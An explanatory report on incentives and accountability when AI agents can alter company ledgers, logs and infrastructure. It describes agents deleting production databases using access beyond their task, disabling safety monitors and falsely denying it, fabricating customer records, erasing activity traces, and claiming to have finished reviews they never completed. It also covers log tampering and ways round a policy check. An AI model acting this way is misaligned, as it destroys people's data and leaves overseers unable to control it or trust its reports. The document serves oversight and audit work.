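# Incentives and accountability when AI agents can alter company records and infrastructure

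## AI agents that can change a company's records

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works through a task over many steps by calling tools that read or change things outside the model. A chatbot asked about an unpaid invoice replies with text, while an agent with the right tools can open the company's accounts, enter the amount owed and send the money. Companies now use such agents on their records, meaning the data a business relies on as true (ledgers, customer files, test results), and on the databases and cloud systems that hold those records. Some agents can also edit the log of their own actions.

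Large firms are much more likely than smaller ones to be scaling AI agents. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organizations' use of AI in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. The survey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", and respondents most often placed them in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. These figures do not separate agents that sort support tickets from agents that pay suppliers, so they give only a loose upper bound on how many companies have given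 an agent access to their ledger.

### How an agent acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". As an example of this loop, suppose a wholesale company's accounts department uses an agent for supplier invoices. The agent reads invoices from a mailbox, edits the supplier ledger (the list of whom the company owes, how much, and which bank account to pay), releases payments through the bank's online interface, and keeps its own log. An invoice for $8,400 arrives from a packaging supplier.

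The software that runs the agent, known as the harness, first assembles a text containing the company's instructions, a description of each tool and the new invoice, and sends it to the model. The model cannot change the ledger directly. It can only return text, which may include a tool call that names a tool and supplies the details, such as "add ledger entry, packaging supplier, $8,400". The harness parses the call and carries it out by presenting a credential, such as a password or an API key (a string of characters that lets one program into another), to the accounting system, which then changes the ledger. The harness adds the result to the text, writes an entry in the log, and sends the longer text back to the model, which proposes the next call. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its maximum number of steps.

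The accounting system checks whether the credential is valid and what it permits, but it cannot check whether the model read the invoice correctly or whether the invoice was genuine. The credential therefore determines what the agent *can* change, but what it is *supposed* to change often appears only in its instructions, and the two may differ widely. If the wholesaler writes "never pay more than $10,000 without asking" into the instructions but issues a credential good for any amount, the limit holds only as long as the model follows it. Pirch and colleagues found this weakness in the agents they studied, which were open-source assistants running on users' own machines. The instruction files steered the model but enforced nothing, and later text could override them. Corporate products may have tighter controls around the model, but a written instruction is no stronger there.

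The harness can also hold each tool call until a person approves it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way unless the user changes the settings, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

### The parties

The wholesaler in this example is the operator, the company that runs an agent in its own business (EU law uses the word "deployer"). The provider is the company that develops the model or sells the agent product. The developer and the seller can be different firms, and the operator may have built the harness itself. An employee, here a clerk in accounts payable, delegates the task. The packaging supplier is a third party that never agreed to deal with an agent, yet it goes unpaid if the ledger holds the wrong bank account. A customer whose file an agent edits is also a third party and can be harmed by an error in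 a similar way. An internal or external auditor later has to establish whether the records are true.

These parties see very different amounts of what the agent did. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that the deployer can generally see all of an agent's outputs, while the provider of a tool or service sees only the part that reaches its own service. At the wholesaler, the bank receives a payment order with a valid credential but never sees the invoice behind it. The supplier sees only whether money arrives. The clerk reads whatever summary the agent returns. The model's provider handles the model's input and output text, but learns what the bank or the accounting system did only from what the harness passes back. Only the operator can see the whole run, and it sees most of it through the log.

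The quality of that log therefore matters a great deal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility. It defines auditability as the property of a system that leaves enough trustworthy evidence to do this, and argues that accountability is impossible without it. Responsibility for an agent's action often runs along a chain from the user to the agent, then to a tool and an outside service, perhaps with a human approval on the way. A log that records only the last link shows which program sent the payment, but not who or what caused it.

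### Records and infrastructure

Write access is permission to create, change or delete data or system settings. An agent with write access to company records can enter false information that the business then acts on. If an accounts agent records an $8,400 bill as $84,000, the company may pay the wrong sum, and its accounts will overstate what it owes until somebody notices.

Infrastructure holds the records, so an agent that can change databases, cloud settings or backups could delete a company's entire ledger and its backup without editing a single entry. An agent that pays invoices does not need this access, but it could easily end up with it if whoever set it up reused a database administrator's credential because that was convenient.

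*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), based on work at the UK AI Security Institute, offers the broadest evidence of how much write access agents have in practice. Stein classified 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of estimated usage. The trend is clear, but the estimates rely on downloads, which measure what developers installed rather than what agents then called, and they exclude tools that companies build privately.

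Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Unlike a tool that can only add ledger entries, a tool that operates a computer gives the agent access to whatever the logged-in account can reach, which may well include the folder where the log is stored. Most of the action tools in Stein's data support medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some execute financial transactions.

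Anthropic's own figures are more reassuring. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its programming interface, 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. Nearly half the calls concerned software engineering, while finance and other business uses made up a few percent each at most. These numbers are rough, because the sample covers one provider's customers and Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls from what was visible in each one. Being able to reverse a change also helps less with ledgers than with most things, because errors can cause harm before anyone notices them. A wrong bank account number takes seconds to correct, but every payment made before then goes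 to the wrong place.

The closest figure for infrastructure comes from the trade press. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56 percent of respondents said they already let certain changes go into live systems after automated checks but no human review, or were building toward this within a year, down from 75 percent in July. The one-month drop deserves little weight because it may reflect who answered as much as any change of mind. The question also combines companies that do this with companies that intend to. Still, more than half is a large share to be either removing the last human check on an agent's changes to live systems or planning to.

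### The agent's own log

The activity log records what the agent did. When a ledger entry looks wrong, the clerk or the auditor will check the log first. If the accounts agent can write to the ledger but not to the log, a bad ledger entry should leave a trace in the log. If it can also write to the log, the auditor is checking the agent's work against a record that the agent could have changed.

The problem is much older than AI. In its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns that people with privileged access who are themselves the subject of an audit may undermine the evidence "by inhibiting audit activities or modifying audit records". Its remedy is to restrict control over logging to a smaller group of privileged users. Financial auditors follow a similar principle.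 Under *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone.

Companies have long applied separation of duties to their staff, the rule that no single party can carry out, approve and record the same transaction. Few finance directors would let a new clerk do all three, but an accounts agent does so when it approves an invoice, releases the payment and records that everything was in order.

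Removing the agent's permission to edit the log file helps, but it does not make the log independent, because the harness normally writes the log and is itself part of the system under examination. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, the ready-made software from which developers build harnesses. In all sixteen, the harness was the only writer of the record, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it. A language model read the source code and cited the file and line for each verdict. A second model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the frameworks and gave the sixteenth partial credit. Human annotators did not re-check this finding, but it is consistent with a survey by Nian and colleagues, who found only two existing approaches that offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection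 for their records.

A weak log also hurts an innocent operator, even when no one suspects the agent of bad intent. If the agent changed the supplier's bank details in response to a genuine request, but the supplier claims the change was unauthorized, the wholesaler has only the agent's own record to prove otherwise. Hash chains, which expose later edits, and records written by a separate component each address part of this problem.

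### Omission, rewrite and fabrication

A record is falsified if it misstates what happened, whether or not anyone intended it to. Dai and colleagues divide falsification into omission, rewrite and fabrication, and these categories apply to ledgers as well as logs.

A log can also mislead by omission, as when the accounts agent pays the packaging supplier twice and the log shows one payment. Dai and colleagues found a real case in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming tasks, which accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved a record that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, tool calls were missing from the record in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Every line in those records is accurate, and the records appear complete.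 Such omissions seem uncommon in other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

An example from Nian and colleagues suggests that leaving refused calls out of a log can hide a problem. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the message, and a human approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether it passed on the first attempt or got around the policy on a retry. A log entry can also be incomplete, for example when it shows that the agent queried a database but not what the agent requested or received.

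A rewrite changes an entry so that it no longer matches what happened. Dai and colleagues altered records in their experiments so that a failing test appeared as a pass, or one filename replaced another. At the wholesaler, a rewrite might turn "payment failed" into "paid", and the supplier's reminders would then look like the supplier's mistake. Bookkeepers usually correct a ledger by adding a new entry and leaving the original in place, so that a later reader can see both. An agent that overwrites the old figure destroys that history, even when the new figure is right.

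A fabrication adds something that never happened. The accounts agent might log "confirmed new bank details with supplier by telephone" when nobody made a call. A language model can produce this sentence without anything like a plan to deceive, because such notes usually appear at that point in a payment file.

An investigator can test a fabricated entry, for example by having the clerk ring the supplier and ask about the call. But an investigator can find an omission only by comparing the log with a record that someone else wrote. The wholesaler has such a record for payments, because the bank issues its own statement, but it may have only the log for the ledger edits and the checks the agent reports having made.

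## Destroyed, misreported and falsified records

An agent can leave a company with wrong information by falsifying a record, destroying it, or leaving it intact and telling somebody something false about it. These failures often happen together, but the operator needs something different to recover from each.

If the wholesaler's accounts agent deletes the supplier ledger, the clerk will probably notice by the next morning, and the wholesaler will need a copy that the agent could not reach to restore it. If the agent tells the clerk that a failed payment went through, the ledger still shows the bill as unpaid, so the clerk can catch the error by checking the ledger. But if the agent also marks the bill as paid in the ledger, the clerk needs the bank statement to catch the error.

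A false report easily becomes a falsified record. If an agent falsely tells a clerk in chat that a supplier was "paid on Tuesday", the claim becomes a company record once the clerk pastes it into the payment file. The activity log can cause the same confusion, because many harnesses save the model's messages alongside its tool calls. A log containing the message "I have paid the supplier" may accurately record what the agent wrote, but it misleads an auditor who takes it as evidence that the agent made the payment.

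### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Crane, published the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered.

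According to Crane, the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where programmers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for another credential and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

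The next day, a Saturday, people turned up to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment histories. Stripe was also still billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

So the destruction also left a record falsified by omission. Each entry in the restored database may have been correct as of January, but three months of customers and reservations were missing, and nothing in it would have shown a newcomer that they had existed. Crane could fill the gaps only because other parties had kept records of the same events.

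Railway has confirmed the part of Crane's account that it could observe. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab agrees that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He also agrees that Railway's API carried out the command immediately, with no way to undo it, although the company's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours. But the routine task, the credential mismatch and the search for a token all come from Crane, who seems to have learned at least some of this from the agent. Futurism warned for that reason that his account is not wholly reliable.

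When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the principles it had broken. He calls this a confession and treats it as evidence on the record, but it is weaker evidence than that because a language model explaining an earlier action writes a plausible answer from the text available to it. That text usually includes the steps the model took but may not include what caused them. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits what happened and may be right, but an equally fluent wrong answer would fit too.

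The agent's list also needs a closer reading than it got in most headlines. One of the rules it quotes forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command. The agent applied the rule anyway, arguing that deleting a database is far worse. That is a reasonable view of the spirit of the rule, but the written safeguard did not quite cover the case. The agent also quotes a rule against guessing, which it did break if its own account is true.

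Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says he created it to add and remove web domains, that nothing warned him it could do more, and that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that this token covered the whole account and that narrower ones existed, including tokens tied to a single project, but he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A project token could have limited which volumes the agent could delete. However, apart from a login route meant for other companies' apps, Abdelwahab does not describe any credential that could only change domains.

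The disagreement about the backups mattered more. Crane believed they were gone, and he cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the agent's command made the backups *look* unavailable in the dashboard. He says the customer has all its data back, but not which copy Railway used. Upsun, another hosting company, dates the recovery to Sunday evening. Crane confirmed the recovery in an April 27 post. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the post and describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

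PocketOS's data was therefore out of reach for roughly two days, and Crane's post, which many people read as describing a permanent loss, was out of date soon after he wrote it. Rental clerks working that Saturday morning still could not use the copy held at Railway. The recovery may also have left records to reconcile, since any bookings that rental firms took on the old backup over the weekend would have been missing from the recovered database.

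Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", but Upsun quotes him as later saying that "if you (or your agent) authenticate, and call delete, we will honor that request." Most such interfaces have worked that way for years. Railway has nevertheless changed its own so that deletions sent by software now also wait 48 hours. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

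### False reports about finished work

False reports by agents attract less attention than the deletion of a production database, but they are probably much more common. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) described simple forms of deception, such as pretending to have completed a task, as the most common failures of this kind in models already in use. A company that relies on an agent's closing summary is exposed to this failure, perhaps more so if training has rewarded the model for appearing to succeed.

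In several of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted that report. The agents ran in a live laboratory environment and had email accounts, file systems, persistent memory, access to the chat platform Discord and the ability to run commands on a computer. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some making ordinary requests and others trying to cause trouble.

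In one of these cases, someone other than the agent's owner asked the agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its local email setup, which its owner needed, and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the email provider's server, where the owner could have found it by logging in to the account. The case shows why an operator should check the system itself and not the agent's summary of it. The study was exploratory and the researchers chose which cases to present, so it cannot show how often agents do this.

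### OpenAI's two October cases

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two agents doing internal programming work had weakened the software that monitors its agents for misbehavior. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that the disclosure appeared on the company's Alignment Research Blog and that the models involved are available to the public.

In the first case, on October 3, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks out of employee feedback on Slack and told it not to send messages while it searched. The agent first concluded that this instruction did not cover the safety alerts that go to OpenAI's security team, but later treated it as a reason to suppress them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The monitor kept recording its findings,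 but nobody received the warnings. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

This case doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. As far as the published accounts show, the monitor's findings were intact and what the agent told the researcher was true. The researcher still got a false impression, because the agent left out what the researcher would most have wanted to know. An accurate record gives an operator little protection if nobody looks at it.

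In the second case, on October 6, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was changing a user's program to match existing code that had no monitor configured. The agent removed the program's monitoring integration, although another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. It then reported the work as finished without mentioning the removal. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it answered, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

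OpenAI counts the agent's answer as false. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), a report by ABC Audio, quotes the company as stating that the agent "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor." The word "enabled" might be arguable if the monitor was present in the code but not running, but the user had asked a plain question and would have understood the answer as a no.

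The denial is strictly a false report, because anyone who compared the old and new versions of the code could still see the truth. The removal could have done more lasting damage to the records. A program that runs without its monitor produces no warnings, and someone who later finds none may conclude that nothing went wrong. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has seen several other cases in which an agent launched software with monitoring turned off, although the agents themselves were still monitored.

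Both October cases were discovered the same day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). But neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team. The company listed no outside parties as affected, according to Ghaffary's *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (2026). OpenAI has since specifically instructed the automatic reviewer that checks its agents' programming work to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a case that monitoring is adequate for each category of work, and to shut down whatever falls short.

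About a dozen news outlets covered these events, but they all relied on the same disclosure, so their coverage does not independently confirm it. The evidence comes from OpenAI's investigation of its own agents, but OpenAI is unlikely to have exaggerated because the disclosure embarrassed the company.

### Invented customers and missing traces

The best-known case of an agent putting false data into a business database, which did not happen in the PocketOS or OpenAI cases, dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with the programming platform Replit's agent and posting about it as he went. By his account, the agent deleted his production database during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he could not roll the database back, but he tried and it worked. It had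 also filled a database with about 4,000 made-up people.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Both Lemkin and Masad therefore attest to the deletion, while the evidence for the invented people comes mainly from Lemkin's posts. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the case does not show how often current agents invent data. It is still useful because all three failures occurred in one project and Lemkin needed a different remedy for each. The rollback recovered the deleted data and disproved the false report, but he could not have used it to identify which customers were real.

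Programmers routinely and legitimately use made-up customers to test software. These customers falsify a company record only when they are stored where the business expects real people. Inside the database, a well-made fake with a plausible name and a valid-looking email address looks the same as a real customer. Evidence from outside the database, such as a payment or a delivery, can show which customers are real. Crane used the same kind of evidence to rebuild his missing bookings.

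The records agents leave of their own activity can also be incomplete. *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports on an investigation by the security firm Asymmetric Security into how OpenAI agents had gained unauthorized access to Australian government websites and the sites of other public bodies. The firm found that the agents had tried to erase traces of their activity, but could not determine whether they did so deliberately. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August, after the agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, that its models sometimes tried to erase or change their own activity logs during internal tests.

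### Whether intent matters

People who describe these cases often take a position on intent without arguing for it. OpenAI's report uses "falsely claimed" for the Astra agent's denial, which means only that the denial was untrue. Marcus Williams, an AI safety researcher at the company, wrote that the agent "lied", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, which quotes him via The Verge. Lying normally means stating something one believes to be untrue in order to deceive. Williams may have meant the word loosely, but taken literally it implies that the agent intended to deceive, and OpenAI says it cannot yet explain the agent's behavior.

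One reason to judge by effect is that people who rely on a record suffer the same harm whether the agent damaged it by mistake or on purpose. Knowing that the agent had meant well would not have helped the rental firms that could not find Saturday's bookings. If the wholesaler's ledger shows a payment that never happened, the supplier goes unpaid whether the agent misread a bank message or made the payment up.

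Nobody can yet establish intent reliably, even with far better access than an ordinary company has. Asymmetric Security could not do it from the traces. OpenAI has the models and the transcripts of what its agents did, and it still told the public that it had no "satisfying explanation". A wholesaler that rents a model through a provider's interface cannot examine the model's internals. If a company responded seriously only to deliberate falsification, it would almost never respond seriously, and it could excuse nearly any incident as a misunderstanding.

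US government agencies have taken roughly this approach. On October 16, 2026, a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), together with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents in the training and evaluation of very advanced AI. The Vanguard USA summarizes their definition of a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. The definition does not mention what the agent was trying to achieve.

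The definition still requires somebody to decide what counts as uninstructed, and both of OpenAI's agents read their instructions as permission. The operator can usually settle this by asking the person who gave the instructions. The researcher who wrote "don't send messages" knows whether that included security alerts. The definition also covers the removal of a monitor but not a false report about the removal, because the report compromises no control by itself. A company that adopted this definition alone could therefore leave the false report out of its incident records.

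Finding the cause helps the operator decide what to do next. If the Sol agent misunderstood the scope of an instruction, clearer instructions might prevent a repeat. But if the models have some tendency to avoid oversight and look for a justification, a clearer instruction will remove one justification and the agent may find another. The cause also affects how far the operator should trust the agent's other work. Similarly, financial auditors look for material misstatements whether error or fraud produced them, but when they find signs of fraud, they start to doubt everything else from the same source.

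The known facts of the October cases are mixed on whether the agents were trying to evade monitoring, but simple inattention does not explain the cases well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, a Reuters report, quotes OpenAI as saying that both agents "considered whether monitoring safeguards should be preserved" before they weakened them. Mynavi News adds that the Astra agent recognized that its new code would leave out the monitoring and regarded this as a good result, which makes it hard to attribute the later denial to ignorance. However, both agents were doing ordinary work, and in both cases weakening the monitor followed from an overly literal reading of the task. OpenAI suggests that the behavior could be what it calls "benign" over-persistence, which roughly means continuing a task past the point where the agent should have stopped.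 CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes the company as still undecided between overzealous instruction-following and a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

OpenAI plans three kinds of test to find out, according to Help Net Security. The first, paired evaluations, would presumably give agents two versions of a task that differ in one respect, such as whether the component missing from the reference code is a safety monitor or something routine like a spelling checker. If agents drop the monitor much more often than the spelling checker, the literal reading of instructions cannot be the whole explanation. The second test restarts an agent many times from the same point in its work, to see whether the decision was a fluke or the model's usual choice. The third examines the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text,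 for signs of what influenced the decision.

Earlier work gives some reason to think that such research can help. In a 2025 study with Apollo Research, OpenAI measured "covert actions", defined as deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to the task. The researchers trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. This training targets concealment, so it would probably do less for an agent that misreads its instructions in good faith. The measure also depends heavily on judging whether an act was deliberate. OpenAI acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning, and that models may behave better when they recognize a test. Both models are also old by now.

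The cause seems to matter more in practice when the agent can reach the safeguard. Abdelwahab attributes the PocketOS deletion to an agent that had drifted in its interpretation of the task and had little sense of what the volume was for. He may be wrong, but that would make little difference to Railway's remedy, a 48-hour delay on deletions. The delay protects the customer from a confused agent, a malicious one or a tired employee, provided that none of them can shorten it. OpenAI's agents had write access to the monitoring itself, so the company has to ask whether they would weaken the next safeguard too.

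A company should decide what to do with a falsified record based on the effect of the falsification. The wholesaler's clerk should correct a false ledger entry the same day, without waiting to learn why the agent made it. Whether the agent should keep paying invoices is a harder question, and the answer depends on the cause. The wholesaler will usually be unable to find the cause, so it would be wise to assume that the agent could falsify a record again and to keep the bank statement where the agent cannot edit it.

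## Incentives on companies, providers and agents

The wholesaler could keep its bank statement out of the accounts agent's reach with very little effort or expense. Whether a company takes precautions like this depends partly on who bears the loss when something goes wrong and whether anyone finds out. Economists study such situations as the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, hands work to a second party, who decides how to do it. The principal bears much of the resulting gain or loss but sees only a signal of what the second party did, such as a sales figure or a report. Economists call the second party the agent, but "delegate" is clearer where AI agents are also involved.

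An AI agent acts for the company that runs it. That company, in a sense, acts for its customers and suppliers, who bear part of the loss if it gives the agent too much access. The agent's provider also makes choices, such as default settings, that mostly affect the company running the agent.

### The value of a second signal

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed what happens when the principal cannot see how hard the delegate works and the outcome depends on both effort and luck. If the principal could see the effort, she could pay a steady wage on condition that the delegate made it. Since she sees only the outcome, she has to tie pay to it, and the delegate then loses money through bad luck as well as idleness. A delegate who dislikes risk wants compensation for that, so the two end up worse off than if the effort were visible.

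Holmström also showed that any further information about the delegate's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the exact condition. A second signal y is valuable if and only if it carries information about the delegate's effort e beyond what the first signal x already shows. It is worthless when the probability of seeing both signals can be split like this:

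f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

The last term does not contain e, so once the principal knows x, learning y tells her nothing more about the effort.

Suppose the first signal, x, is the accounts agent's own log. A dashboard that the wholesaler builds from that log is worthless as a second signal, because it depends only on what the agent wrote. The bank statement is worth having because it depends on what the agent did, even if it arrives a week late and combines several payments, provided that it costs less to collect than it saves.

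### Measured and unmeasured work

Most jobs include both tasks that a manager can count and tasks that a manager can't. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a delegate who divides limited attention between the two. Rewarding the countable task draws attention away from the other one. In their example, critics of tying teachers' pay to test scores expect teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills on the test. A fixed wage can therefore be best, even when the countable task can be measured well and the delegate would respond strongly to a bonus.

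The problem is worse when the delegate can raise the measure without doing anything useful. In his lecture, Holmström considers a measure x = e₁ + e₂, where e₁ is real work, e₂ is manipulation, and the principal benefits only from e₁. For example, suppose each kind of effort costs the delegate half its square, and the principal pays α for each unit of x. The delegate then chooses e₁ = e₂ = α. The real work is worth α and the two efforts together cost α², so the total gain is α − α², which is largest when α is one half. When α is 1, the total gain is zero because the cost of the manipulation cancels the net gain from the real work.

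Holmström's real-world example is the bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales performance daily. As the bank tightened its goals, some managers opened accounts for customers without their knowledge. These accounts were fabricated company records, and the managers created them because the bank was counting accounts. The fabricated accounts earned Wells Fargo about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties. Holmström considers the damage to its reputation by far the greatest harm to the bank.

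### Staff under AI mandates

Many companies now press their staff to use AI, and some set numerical targets. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the main version.

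The multitask theory suggests that developers might inflate the count, for example by splitting one change into several, or neglect uncounted work, such as reviewing each other's changes. The researchers found little sign of inflation. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, but the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine changes. The number of pull requests barely changed when the officer announced the target, but rose as individual developers started using AI and gained experience with it.

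Human review became thinner. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Over the same period, the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Reviewers continued to approve around half of all changes without comment. An auditor might take such an approval as evidence that a person had checked the code, but it looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour reading or just clicked a button. A target that leaves reviewers short of time can therefore make a company's records less reliable even if nobody falsifies anything.

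These findings fit the theory but don't prove that the target caused the decline in review. The study has no comparison company, and a surge in volume would strain a limited pool of reviewers even without a target. Review is also limited in open-source projects, where contributors mostly have no such target. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person together with AI were closed without explicit review.

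*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so part of it may come from who uses AI most.

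It is also unclear how much harm the thinner review did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, but people would not have reversed a change because of a defect they had not yet noticed.

### Agents trained on scores

AI companies train models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Like the principal, the grader may see only the final report. In that case, a convincing account of unfinished work may score as well as finished work, and an honest admission that the work is unfinished may score worse.

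Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents report work they have not done. They gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check before a software release, with no pressure to cheat. They compared each agent's final report with a transcript of what it had read. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed 58 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

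The test was lenient in that reading a single line counted as opening a file. But the researchers built long, demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates should not be applied to an agent that enters one invoice at a time. They are more relevant to a job like "check all 600 supplier accounts for duplicates".

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they did not test this. Graders may have rewarded false claims because they could not tell them from true ones. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. A model trained on such tasks could have learned to report completion rather than to complete the work, and the difference would show only on tedious jobs. Better graders would address the first cause, while the second seems to call for harder training tasks.

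Some direct evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed to have completed the review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs, so either this training was too narrow or the graders were only part of the cause.

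In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also blames poor grading of hard-to-check work. He draws mainly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and says he gives agents unusually difficult jobs. In his experience, an agent that has skipped part of a task typically admits it as soon as he asks whether it followed all the instructions. Asking directly is therefore worthwhile, though OpenAI's Astra agent answered such a question falsely in October. A November 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because cheating raises their score.

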